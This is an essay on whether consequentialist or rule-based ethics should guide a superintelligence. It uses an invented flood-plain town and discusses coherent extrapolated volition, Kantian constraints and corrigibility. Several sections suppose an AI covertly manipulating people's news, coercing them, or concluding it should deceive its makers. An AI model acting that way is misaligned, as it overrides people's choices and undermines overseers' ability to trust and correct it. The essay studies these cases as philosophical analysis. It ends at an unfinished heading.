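# Consequentialist and rule-based ethics as guides for a superintelligent system, and the place of liberty and fairness

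## The question and the ideas it depends on

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Writers use "friendly AI" to mean a superintelligence that reliably acts for people's good. Before anyone can build one, someone has to decide what standard it should use to choose its actions. Saying that it should serve human values does not settle this, because two people can agree that lives, freedom and fair treatment are what count. They can still disagree about whether the system should bring about as much of these as possible or respect them in its own conduct, whatever the result.

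Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits the alignment problem into a technical part (how to get values into a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do) and a normative part (which values to put there). Gabriel describes several approaches to the normative part. A utilitarian would design AI to create the greatest happiness for the largest number of people or sentient creatures. A Kantian would hold it to principles we could rationally will as universal law. Others want AI to follow human instructions, intentions or desires, though Gabriel thinks this probably needs limits, since people may direct an AI to harm others or themselves.

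### A town on a flood plain

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A town stands on a flood plain, with a 10% chance of a flood that would kill 1,000 residents. Staying therefore means 100 expected deaths (0.10 × 1,000). The residents will soon vote on whether to leave. A superintelligence that advises the town can already tell that they will vote to stay, even after a clear warning. It has three options:

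- **A:** warn the residents and accept their vote.
- **B:** covertly change their minds, for instance by arranging what news each of them sees, so that they vote to leave.
- **C:** move everyone by force.

We assume that B and C both work and that nobody dies in the move. This is generous to B and C, but it rules out the easy objection that interfering would fail anyway. Both are cases of paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Under A, the residents could still defer to the system by adopting its judgment about what to do in place of their own, but in this town they choose not to.

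### Judging acts by their outcomes

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if its outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. Its classic form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who held that pleasure is the only basic good and pain the only basic evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks that doctrine into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. A consequentialist can therefore drop the claim about pleasure and keep the rest, and many do, counting freedom, knowledge, friendship or fairness as goods in their own right. But all consequentialists hold that rightness depends only on consequences, so a promise made yesterday matters only because of the effects that breaking it would have from now on.

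Nobody knows for certain what an act will lead to, so a consequentialist also needs a way to choose under uncertainty. The usual one is the expected-utility rule: choose the act *a* with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, U(o) is a number representing how good that outcome is, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes.

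The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain, while leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. Whoever fills in U therefore has to decide how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how the outcomes rank.

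The formula doesn't specify what U measures. The classical utilitarians meant pleasure or happiness. Decision theorists today usually mean the strength of someone's preferences, and the philosopher John Broome means how good things objectively are. The arithmetic works equally well for a good U and a terrible one, so for the makers of a superintelligence most of the difficulty is in choosing U.

The simplest U for the flood plain subtracts one for every death. Option A then scores 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 0 = −100, while options B and C both score 0. Under this U, A is the worst option, and B and C tie, even though one is covert manipulation and the other is forced removal. A consequentialist may well answer that U should also put a value on the residents' freedom.

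The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, cautions that having a utility function is different from being a consequentialist. Someone can judge acts by their consequences without having preferences consistent enough to be represented by a utility function. A utility function can also have the same effect as a rule. If U is minus one million for any outcome in which the system has manipulated or coerced anybody, the formula picks A. Philosophers call it consequentialising when a rule-based view is restated as a ranking of outcomes that recommends the same acts. Some of them argue that any plausible moral theory can be restated this way. If they are right, calling a theory consequentialist means little, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and anyone assessing a proposed system should ask which acts it would choose.

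### Judging acts by rules

Rule-based ethics, or deontology, is the view that some acts are required or forbidden for reasons other than the value of their outcomes. Suppose you promised to help a friend move house, then find you could produce slightly more happiness by spending the day elsewhere. A deontologist thinks you should normally still help your friend, because you promised.

A constraint is a rule that forbids a kind of act even when the act would produce a better outcome. For example, a doctor who follows a constraint against lying will not lie to a patient about a test result, even if the lie would do the patient good. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) limits the term to restrictions that do not stem from special relationships, such as those within a family. The standard test case is Transplant, in which a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one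 healthy patient and distributing the organs. Almost everyone condemns the operation, even though it would save more lives than it takes.

Some deontologists treat constraints as absolute. Others prefer threshold rules, which are constraints that give way when keeping them would cause enough harm. For example, a driver who would never run a red light to get to work on time might run one on an empty road if a passenger were bleeding to death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) uses the example of torture. If the threshold is between two lives and a thousand, one may not torture an innocent person to save two people but may do so to save a thousand. Critics ask why the threshold should be a thousand rather than nine hundred or two thousand, and there is no settled answer.

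The flood plain example shows another gap. Suppose the rule against manipulating a town stops applying when following it would lead to 500 deaths. If the residents stay, the expected number of deaths is 100, but a flood would kill 1,000. The rule still applies if the threshold refers to expected deaths, but not if it refers to deaths in a flood, so the rule would have to specify which.

Many constraints are also agent-relative, meaning that each agent must avoid doing the prohibited act itself, rather than minimise such acts by everyone. If I accept an agent-relative rule against lying, I may not tell one lie even to stop two colleagues from telling theirs. As Rawling explains in *Deontology*, a consequentialist who thinks intentional killing is bad will want less of it overall, and so may require you to kill one innocent person if nothing else would prevent many more killings.

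Opponents call the agent-relative position paradoxical because it treats violations as very bad, yet forbids one that would prevent five others. Deontologists commonly reply that the duty is personal, so an agent cannot justify its own violation by pointing to the violations it would prevent others from committing. Suppose a second AI system is about to manipulate five towns, and the first can stop it only by manipulating one. The first system would have to do so if its goal were to minimise manipulation, but an agent-relative constraint would forbid it.

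For the single town, a rule against manipulation excludes B and a rule against coercion excludes C, which leaves A. Absolute rules give this result without any estimate of the flood risk, so they are easy to apply. The main complaint against them is that, for the same reason, the result would not change if the expected deaths were 100,000.

Virtue ethics holds that right action comes from good character traits, such as honesty and kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the example of someone who plainly needs help. A utilitarian helps because doing so produces the most well-being, a deontologist because a moral rule such as the Golden Rule requires it, and a virtue ethicist because helping is charitable.

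### Liberty and fairness

"Liberty" covers at least three things that a superintelligence might protect or destroy. One is non-interference, which means that nobody actually blocks a person's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives the example of a driver who turns left, then right, with no roadblock and nobody giving orders. The driver is free by this standard, but is rushing to the tobacco shop before it closes because of a craving the driver would rather not have, and is about to miss a train to an important appointment. In a 1958 essay, Isaiah Berlin called freedom from outside obstacles negative liberty and control over one's own life positive liberty.

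Self-direction is a modest form of positive liberty in which a person's own decisions make a real difference to how their life goes. Berlin worried about stronger forms that appeal to a "true" or rational self, because they let people claim that forcing someone to do the rational thing sets that person free. A defender of option C could argue this by claiming that fully rational residents would want to leave. The philosopher John Christman blocks the argument by making positive liberty depend on how people come to want something, not on what they want. On his account, force cannot make anyone freer, and desires produced by manipulation or deceit are unfree. Option B fails this test even if every resident is happy to move out.

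Non-domination is a conception of liberty in which a person is free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to block their choices, whether or not that power is used. The usual example is a slave whose kind master never interferes, but who is unfree because the master could. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, builds on Berlin's picture of freedom as a set of open doors. Even if every door is open, a person walks through only with the doorkeeper's permission if the doorkeeper can shut any door at will.

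| Option | Expected deaths | Rule against manipulation and coercion | Non-interference | Self-direction | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: warn, accept the vote | 100 | allows it | kept | kept | lacking |
| B: covertly change minds | 0 | forbids it | disputed | lost | lacking |
| C: move everyone by force | 0 | forbids it | lost | lost | lacking |

The disputed entry depends on what counts as blocking a choice. On Pettit's reading, Thomas Hobbes thought that only outright prevention takes freedom away, and B doesn't prevent anyone from voting either way. Pettit thinks that misleading people about their options, through deception or manipulation, also blocks choice. The last column assumes that nobody can stop the system from choosing B or C. If so, the residents have a doorkeeper even under A, because the system could still block their choices. This is why some philosophers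 object to a superintelligence however friendly it is.

Fairness has two senses, and something can be fair in one but not the other. The first concerns whose values count. Gabriel argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral theory, so that some people do not simply impose their views on the rest. A town vote is a rough way to do this, though children cannot vote and the residents who want to leave will lose.

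The other sense concerns how gains are shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an outcome in which most people are destitute and a lucky few are extremely rich with one that contains slightly less in total but spreads it almost evenly. Many people prefer the even spread, and some consequentialists build that preference into their measure of a good outcome. On the flood plain, this sense covers who lives on the lowest ground and who would pay for a move. How the costs are divided is a separate question from how the decision is made, since a despot could divide them equally without consulting anyone and a properly run vote could put them all on one street.

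### The designers' ethics and the system's ethics

"Which ethics should a superintelligence have?" combines two questions: which ethics its designers should use to choose a design, and which ethics the system itself should apply. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) similarly distinguishes the values that enter a system during design from the moral reasoning in the system's own deliberation. In Dignum's account, a search engine carries its engineers' values but does no moral reasoning.

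Consequentialists have long distinguished a criterion of rightness, which settles what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose. An investor who cares only about total return, for example, may do best to buy an index fund and stop picking stocks. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that people should calculate the effects on general happiness before every act, and utilitarians often argue that most people would miscalculate if they tried.

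A superintelligence would presumably miscalculate less, which weakens that argument for giving it rules, but its designers might still have built a mistake into it. Suppose they care only about lives, and can let the system override a vote whenever its calculations favour doing so. They think there is a 1% chance that they have got U wrong in a way that would lead the system to kill a million people, which comes to 10,000 expected deaths. Suppose also that a strict rule against manipulation and coercion would prevent that disaster, but would mean accepting the vote in fifty towns like this one, which comes to 5,000 expected deaths. They should then build the system that follows the rule. If the chance of error were 0.1%, the mistake would account for only 1,000 expected deaths, and they should build the system that can override votes. The same concern about their own mistakes could lead them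 to want corrigibility, a system's readiness to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by people.

Conversely, designers who believe in constraints could end up building a maximiser because that is what their tools produce. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, has much the same structure as consequentialism, so Gabriel expects it to be easier to align AI with consequentialist theories than with theories built on rights.

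Designers may also deliberately keep their own ideals out of the system. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) professes a strong individualism and imagines a good superintelligence as one that sets up a world with better rules and then fades into the background. But he refuses to program that picture in, because he holds that designers should not impress their personal values on a friendly AI. He proposes starting instead from what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better (coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV). The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that a value applied this indirectly is still the designer's value, and that many people would take the project as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky answered that dividing a pie three ways is morally better than grabbing all of it, even if the person who divides it does so because they happen to value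 fairness. This answer shows that some ways of choosing for everyone are fairer than others, but it does not meet Hanson's complaint that the others never agreed to let this person choose for them.

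## The consequentialist position: find out what people would want and pursue it

A system that pursues good outcomes needs a measure of how good each outcome is, which is the U in the expected-utility formula. Its designers could write U themselves, but then their moral mistakes would be built into the system's goals. The best-known alternative is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the system works out U from what people would want. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes how it would do this.

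One argument for this approach is that helping somebody means doing what they would want if they knew the facts. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page on the proposal, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from a fridge that holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade, because your friend would ask for it if they could see into the fridge. A superintelligence could foresee the results of its acts far better than you can foresee your friend's reaction, so people would lose a great deal if it ignored those results. In the flood-plain town, a system that checks only whether it has kept its rules may let 1,000 people drown.

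The other argument is that our present values probably contain serious mistakes. Yudkowsky points out that racially segregated buses are within living memory, and asks which of today's ordinary practices will horrify our descendants. In a thought experiment on Arbital, the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence and tell it to bring about glorious deaths in battle. We would want them to have left room to change their minds, and later generations may want the same of us.

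### Decisions and volitions

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision, but says that his volition is to have box B, because he wants the diamond.

Someone who knows Fred's volition can act on it in several ways. Yudkowsky's list includes advising Fred to switch, opening both boxes so that he can look, handing him box B, destroying box A with a flamethrower, quietly moving the diamond into box A, and letting him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. These options vary widely in how much choice they leave Fred, so a full account of what he wants has to include how he would want to be helped.

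To get from a decision to a volition, the system models the person and changes the model in four ways:

- **"Knew more"** corrects errors of fact, such as Fred's belief about the diamond.
- **"Thought faster"** gives the person more time and ability to reason. You might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but a week's thought would show you an easier way that you would prefer.
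- **"Were more the people we wished we were"** gives weight to the character a person aspires to. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The system looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. It leaves the killing out of his volition.
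- **"Had grown up farther together"** models people developing in one another's company, because nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

People also help decide which of their desires count. A smoker who wishes the craving would go away could have the system disregard it.

Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe how much to trust the result. Spread is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, with no way to narrow it down. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. At a short distance you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation, at a medium distance you would need long education and argument, and at a long distance the result would be incomprehensible to you.

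### Combining everyone's wishes

The system then looks for coherence, which means strong agreement among many people's volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Unlike a majority vote, this takes strength of feeling into account. A clear, strong wish held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Ruling out one narrow future leaves far more futures open than steering everyone into one. If spread and muddle grow too large, the system should leave the problem pending and call a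 programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

Two days after writing the first version, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused a procedure for starting a superintelligence with a description of a good world to live in. He now meant CEV as the starting procedure. The system would run it to find out what people want in its place, which might be a legislature, a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. He left his own preferred world, one with a few stable rules, out of the procedure.

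He also moved the rule that a "no" needs less agreement than a "yes" out of the core of the proposal. It may appear in the starting procedure only if it doesn't make the programmers' first version too hard to replace. So the essay describes this protection as likely in the world that CEV produces, but doesn't guarantee it at the start.

### Why a short list of values would fail

CEV is complicated, and it would be much simpler to give the system ten good principles. Yudkowsky's main argument against this is about what the list would leave out. Suppose that human values have 245 components, so that

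U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

and that the designers give the system only ten, V₁ to V₁₀. These will be rough copies, so V₁ will sometimes disagree with U₁. The greater trouble comes from the 235 components that are missing. If liberty is U₁₁, then nothing in V changes when liberty disappears, and the system will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain elsewhere. If cameras in every bedroom would prevent one fatal fall a year, it will install them. Yudkowsky compares this with the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from harm and distress but care nothing for their liberty.

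A longer list would be of limited help. Arbital cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which includes life, health, happiness and some 25 other items, and is still incomplete. Yudkowsky adds that people who propose such lists usually want to give the system moral statements but not the human feelings we use to interpret them.

This argument works best against a list of goals. It is weaker against a list of prohibitions, because a system that may not lie or kill, and has no large aims of its own, has no reason to reduce anybody's liberty. The missing components matter once the system is also strongly pursuing a goal.

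### Doing what is right, or only what is permissible

Even a perfect extrapolation of people's wishes might show that they want something vile. *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, therefore considers telling the system to do whatever is morally right and relying on its intelligence to find out what that is. Nobody would then have to decide how much agreement among people is enough. If there were no moral truths to find, the system could fall back on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) or shut down.

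The true morality may be very bad for us. Suppose the classical utilitarians were right that only pleasure and pain count. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so the system might convert everything within reach, including us, into "hedonium", matter arranged to generate as much pleasure as possible. Häggström (2014) adds in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* that if every sentient life contains more suffering than pleasure, the best achievable total is zero, and the system would exterminate all sentient life to reach it.

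Bostrom's other option is to have the system choose the morally permissible act that humanity's CEV would most prefer. This leaves plenty of room for what people want if morality consists of a few constraints, such as rules against killing and deceit. The option is less safe for us if the strictest form of consequentialism is true and only the best act is ever permissible. The system then has almost no room to follow people's wishes, and hedonium is again a possible result.

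Bostrom would prefer to set aside one galaxy for people and animals and let the system turn the other hundred billion into hedonium. He argues that someone can prefer this and still place great weight on morality, since the loss is such a small fraction of the total. Häggström disagrees because the other galaxies are treated the same either way, so the choice is between, say, 10²⁴ thriving beings in our galaxy and 10⁴⁵ happier ones. He compares the appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström still admits to sharing Bostrom's preference, which suggests that many people would not want a superintelligence to do what is right regardless of what they would lose.

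Dale and Saad (2024) describe a trade-off in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. Designers have established methods for measuring preferences but hardly any for measuring moral rightness. This makes preferences easier to work with, but it does not make them the correct target.

### Would people's wishes converge?

One objection is that people who disagree now might still disagree however long they thought about it. Yudkowsky replies that many disagreements rest on factual errors, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have, which the extrapolation would remove. He also expects hatreds to cancel out, because each group hates a different enemy, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who love everyone, add up. He offers little evidence for this. His impression is that most people want to be better, but he calls this "worthless reasoning".

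His other reply is that CEV doesn't need people to agree on everything. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him as saying that the system should act only on the coherent parts and keep options open elsewhere. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the system to stop a rogue AI from turning them into paperclips, but they would not agree on pizza toppings, so the system should stop the AI and stay out of the choice of toppings. This makes CEV more workable, but the system will do very little if people rarely agree.

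Some critics reject the idea that people share a hidden agreement. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that people have the particular morality of their own culture, with no common goal underneath. It interprets Yudkowsky's story about religious fundamentalists and an atheist, each programming a superintelligence, as showing that both sides discover they share a single volition. But in the story they agree only on a procedure, which the fundamentalists accept because they expect it to vindicate their faith. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) makes a criticism that is harder to answer. It grants that careful versions of CEV use uncertainty to restrain the system, but objects that they still treat our ideal wishes as something "true and deep" that takes precedence over what people want now. That is a fair description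 of CEV, and anyone who thinks that some moral conflicts involve no mistake on either side has reason to object to CEV.

Greater knowledge could also undermine values that people now share. Dale and Saad discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped our values regardless of whether they were true. They compare this to learning that your belief about where baobab trees grow came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief might still be true, but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers use such arguments against selfish values, and Joshua Greene argues that rule-based values are less justified than consequentialist ones. Dale and Saad stress that all this is extremely controversial. But if Greene is right, people who "knew more" might care less about rules against manipulation than we do.

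### Choices that the designers cannot avoid

CEV is meant to keep programmers from imposing their own values, but they still have to decide how far to extrapolate, how much agreement to require, whose wishes to include and what kind of society people "grow up" in. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different final worlds, but he argues that programmers can at least avoid favouring themselves. He would let them try again if the first version fails, but allow at most three attempts, which limits their influence to about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), the information in a choice among three options.

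Some of these choices could be disastrous even if nobody makes them for selfish reasons. Arbital suggests that a kind of parliament could combine people's extrapolated wishes, with each person's delegate bargaining for what that person wants most. Negotiators compare an offer with what they will get if the talks fail. In the version Bostrom first proposed, a randomly chosen delegate would become dictator if the talks failed.

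Thomas Cederborg found the flaw in this. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer. If one of them became dictator, the result would be worth −100 to the others, while an ordinary dictator's world would be worth +1. If the talks fail, the others can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Everyone else would do better to accept a deal worth 0, so the 1% could demand all the resources in the universe in return for leaving them unharmed. Yudkowsky conceded the point in 2023 and added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

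### When values are almost right

Cederborg's example concerns how to combine values, but a small error in the values themselves could be just as bad. Value fragility is the worry that slightly wrong values, pursued very hard, would leave little of worth. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky considers a system whose goal sounds close to what we care about, since it counts a future as good whenever people want something and have it. The easiest way to score highly would be to alter people's brains so that they strongly want something simple to provide. Designers could forbid that, but the system would still judge futures by a different standard from ours, so it could find other ways to score highly. A weak system with this goal might do little more than buy people presents, but a more powerful one would do more damage.

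If CEV worked properly, it would exclude the brain alteration, since people would object to the change in advance. An error in the extrapolation could still let something equally bad through. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. But a good future may look appalling to someone from the past. Many Americans in 1800 would have vetoed the year 2000 because of interracial marriage. A judge might catch a fatal mistake that would otherwise go unnoticed, but the judge's prejudices might also block moral progress.

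In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) thinks an ethical superintelligence is more likely than Bostrom allows, because the system has to work out what its goals mean by fitting them together with its beliefs. Designers cannot write out a complex goal in full, and even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count. One of his examples is a woman who cares about her future pain except on Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday, then has to hire thugs to drag her there because she knows she will change her mind when the day comes. To plan coherently, she has to cooperate with her future self. Petersen acknowledges the philosopher Allan Gibbard's counterexample, a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Consistency alone does not rule out such an agent, so designers would be unwise to count on it.

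These are all thought experiments, and in the worst of them a system pursues its measure without limit. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to settle for a good enough outcome, giving civilisation "emergency first aid" and leaving the rest to us. A system that stopped there would have less chance to exploit a small error in U, although someone would still have to define "good enough".

### Later views of CEV

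Yudkowsky came to think that nobody should try CEV with their first superintelligence. Arbital gives several reasons. A system pursuing CEV would have an open-ended mission and act on its own, which is harder to make safe than a limited task. Terms such as "know more" are also full of value judgements, so the system might have to learn what its makers mean by an instruction before it could work out what humanity would want. Arbital therefore recommends starting with a limited system that carries out one task to remove the immediate danger from AI. Rival groups would agree in advance on CEV as the next step.

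Recent writers have kept parts of the idea. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner of its own attempt to make AI support human flourishing, but it works with many actors with different goals and does not assume that flourishing leads to a single endpoint. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) restates the problem that led Yudkowsky to CEV: fixed values may lock in a mistaken morality, while values that evolve freely may drift until we would no longer recognise them as moral. It proposes preserving a few fundamental principles and letting the system revise everything else.

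The idea also has defenders. LessWrong lists an April 2026 post by habryka titled "Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad". In a December 2025 post on the same list, Roger Dearnaley proposes basing value learning on evolutionary psychology instead.

*Position* (2026), which urges developers to align AI to people's aspirations and not their flaws, raises the problem most relevant to the flood-plain town. If a system following CEV concluded that idealised people would endorse some benevolent deception, it would deceive us. The paper proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no prediction about our wishes could override. This would rule out covertly changing the residents' minds (option B), even if they would approve of it on reflection. The proposal in effect adds constraints to CEV, and a committed consequentialist will ask why the system should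 be honest when everyone affected would prefer that it weren't.

### What CEV would do about the flood

Under CEV, much depends on why the residents would vote to stay. If it is because they don't believe the forecast, they are in Fred's position, and better-informed versions of them would leave. They have already been clearly warned, and Yudkowsky thinks that between two people, it settles the matter if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. But he does not extend this to a superintelligence. He sees little moral difference between a genie shooting Fred and a genie warning him that his wish is deadly, then granting it anyway. This counts against accepting the vote (option A).

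The residents may instead understand the risk and want to stay because the town is their home, or because they think the decision should be theirs. If there are 5,000 of them, all equally exposed, the 100 expected deaths give each resident a 2% chance of dying. A resident who would, on reflection, accept that risk to stop the system from manipulating or moving the town would favour option A, while one who would accept only a 1% risk would prefer that the system step in.

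If the residents were still divided after reflection, the idea that a "no" needs less agreement than a "yes" would not settle the matter, because "don't let us drown" and "don't manipulate us" are both ways of saying no. CEV also covers all of humanity, so people elsewhere would have a say in whether a superintelligence may override the town's vote. Yudkowsky expects direct voting to take over once people know enough for their decisions to match their volitions, but this town has not reached that point. CEV leads to option A if people would, on reflection, value the vote enough to accept the risk, and to B or C if they would look back on it as a formality that nearly killed them.

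## The rule-based position: limit what the system may do

Under CEV as originally proposed, the system may manipulate the town if it predicts that people would approve. The rule-based position is to exclude some acts before the system makes any such prediction.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called limits of this kind side constraints. A taxi driver who merely dislikes driving on the pavement will do it if the passenger is late enough. A driver who treats staying off the pavement as a side constraint considers only routes on the road, then takes the fastest. For a system that uses the expected-utility formula, a side constraint changes which acts it compares:

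choose the act *a* in *P* with the highest EU(a)

Here *P* is the set of permitted acts. If U counts only deaths, a system without rules would choose option B (covertly change the residents' minds) or C (move them by force) over A (warn them and accept their vote). Rules against manipulation and coercion leave only A in *P*, so the system chooses A even though U assigns no value to freedom.

### Respect for persons

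Kant held that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and "never simply as a means". The word "simply" matters, because we use one another as means all the time. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, but the driver agreed to do the job and can leave it. In Transplant, the surgeon uses the healthy patient's organs without the patient's agreement.

Nozick rejected the reply that a greater good can make up for this. On that view, perhaps society can accept a loss to one member for a larger gain overall, just as a person may accept a painful visit to the dentist to avoid worse toothache later. But the person at the dentist benefits later, while the dead patient gets nothing from the five lives saved.

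This argument fits the flood plain less well, because most of the people the system would manipulate are also people it might save. A Kantian can instead object that B's covert manipulation works only if the residents don't know about it, so they have no chance to agree or refuse. A warning gives them a reason to leave that they can judge for themselves.

Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, proposes that AI systems use another of Kant's formulas, the formula of universal law. It permits acting only on maxims that one could will everyone to follow. A maxim is the principle someone acts on, such as "I will break promises when it suits me". Sanwoolu prefers this formula to the formula about means because it demands less of the agent's own rationality and will. Sanwoolu also follows scholars who think all of Kant's formulas give the same results.

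Sanwoolu accepts that Kant wrote for rational, free agents who act out of respect for the moral law, and that AI systems are not like that. But Sanwoolu thinks a system can still follow the procedure. A child who tells the truth because a parent forbids lying does the right thing without understanding the moral theory behind it.

It is harder to explain how the system would find the right maxim to test. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy points out that causing pain is usually wrong, may be acceptable as lawful punishment, and is wrong again if the person punished is innocent. Kant's test does not determine which of these facts belong in the maxim. Sanwoolu replies that people use practical judgment. Someone who made a promise under duress, for example, can replace "always keep promises" with a maxim that makes an exception for duress. Sanwoolu argues that transformers, the type of neural network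 behind current language models, do something equivalent when they use context to distinguish the "lies" in "speak no lies" from the "lies" in "he lies down".

For example, Sanwoolu told Google's Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked it to identify and test Harry's maxim. Gemini suggested that the maxim was to bake with an inefficient oven despite the waste, and rejected it because resources would run out if everyone were wasteful. When Sanwoolu asked for alternatives, Gemini offered a maxim for someone who could not afford a better oven, which might pass, and one that included a promise to find a more sustainable solution, which it rated more likely to pass.

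Gemini can therefore write maxims and follow the outward steps of testing them. But Sanwoolu concedes that Gemini argued from bad consequences, where a Kantian would look for a contradiction in the will. In the case of the loaf of bread, whether Harry's action passed the test also depended on how Gemini described his reasons, which is Dancy's problem again.

The problem could be serious for a superintelligence. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, explains why a maxim of lying for convenience fails. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies. Likewise, if everyone secretly arranged the news to change people's minds, nobody would trust the news. But suppose the system's maxim is "I will secretly arrange the news when I am the only one able to do it and nobody will find out". Everyone could adopt that maxim and people would trust the news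 as much as before. The designers would need a way to stop the system from tailoring its maxims like this.

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) takes a stricter approach by expressing the formula of universal law in formal logic. The formalization assesses agents' purposes as well as their acts, and it derives moral norms without a hand-written list of moral axioms. The paper gives formal proofs for standard examples in Kantian ethics. A system using this logic in a real town would still have to translate the situation into the logic correctly, which includes deciding what the system's own purpose is.

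### Rules for agents who cannot trust themselves

Someone who believes that only outcomes matter can also support rules. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, suggests that evolution shaped people to seize power while sincerely believing that they were doing it for the group. If so, the thought "everyone would be better off if I were in charge" will occur to us whether or not it is true. He calls this "running on corrupted hardware". A person aware of this can adopt a rule never to cheat to gain power, even when cheating seems best for everyone.

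Philosophers often ask whether you should push one person in front of a train if this is certain to save five others. Yudkowsky imagines replying that a human brain can't be that certain, though he admits that this is something of a dodge. He would not give the same reply for AI systems that make well-calibrated estimates. If a friendly AI judged that it should push the one person, he would not take this as a sign that something had gone wrong, although he would expect a superintelligence to find a better option. He thinks the tendency to be corrupted by power is a specific product of human evolution and would not arise by itself in a friendly AI.

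In his argument, the right rule depends on the agent's particular faults. He imagines creatures that overestimate how much their own gains harm others. They would need a rule to benefit themselves even when it seems wrong. Without it, they would stop breathing for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

The human argument therefore does not carry over directly to a superintelligence. Commenters on the essay objected that competition between AI systems might favour those that grab power, much as competition between people did. Even a system with no rivals could have its own faults, since its makers might have chosen the wrong U or training might have given it an unintended goal. A rule can help if it forbids something that faulty systems are much more likely to do than sound ones.

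Suppose that 1% of systems have a faulty goal, and that 90% of these eventually conclude that they should deceive their makers, compared with 0.1% of sound systems. Out of 100,000 systems, 900 faulty ones and 99 sound ones would reach this conclusion. About 90% of the systems that reach it would therefore be faulty, and their makers would probably want all of them to stop.

Yudkowsky has suggested such a rule for an AI whose goals are still under development. If the AI decides that fooling its programmers is right, it should shut down. The shutdown would have to be automatic, because a faulty system that reconsidered would probably decide to carry on.

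This gives designers a good reason to put rules into a system they do not yet trust, but the reason weakens as they come to trust it more. If only 0.01% of systems were faulty, about 8% of those that concluded they should deceive their makers would be faulty, so the rule would mostly stop sound systems. The Kantian objection to manipulation, by contrast, applies however reliable the system is.

### Why rules may tolerate more error than goals

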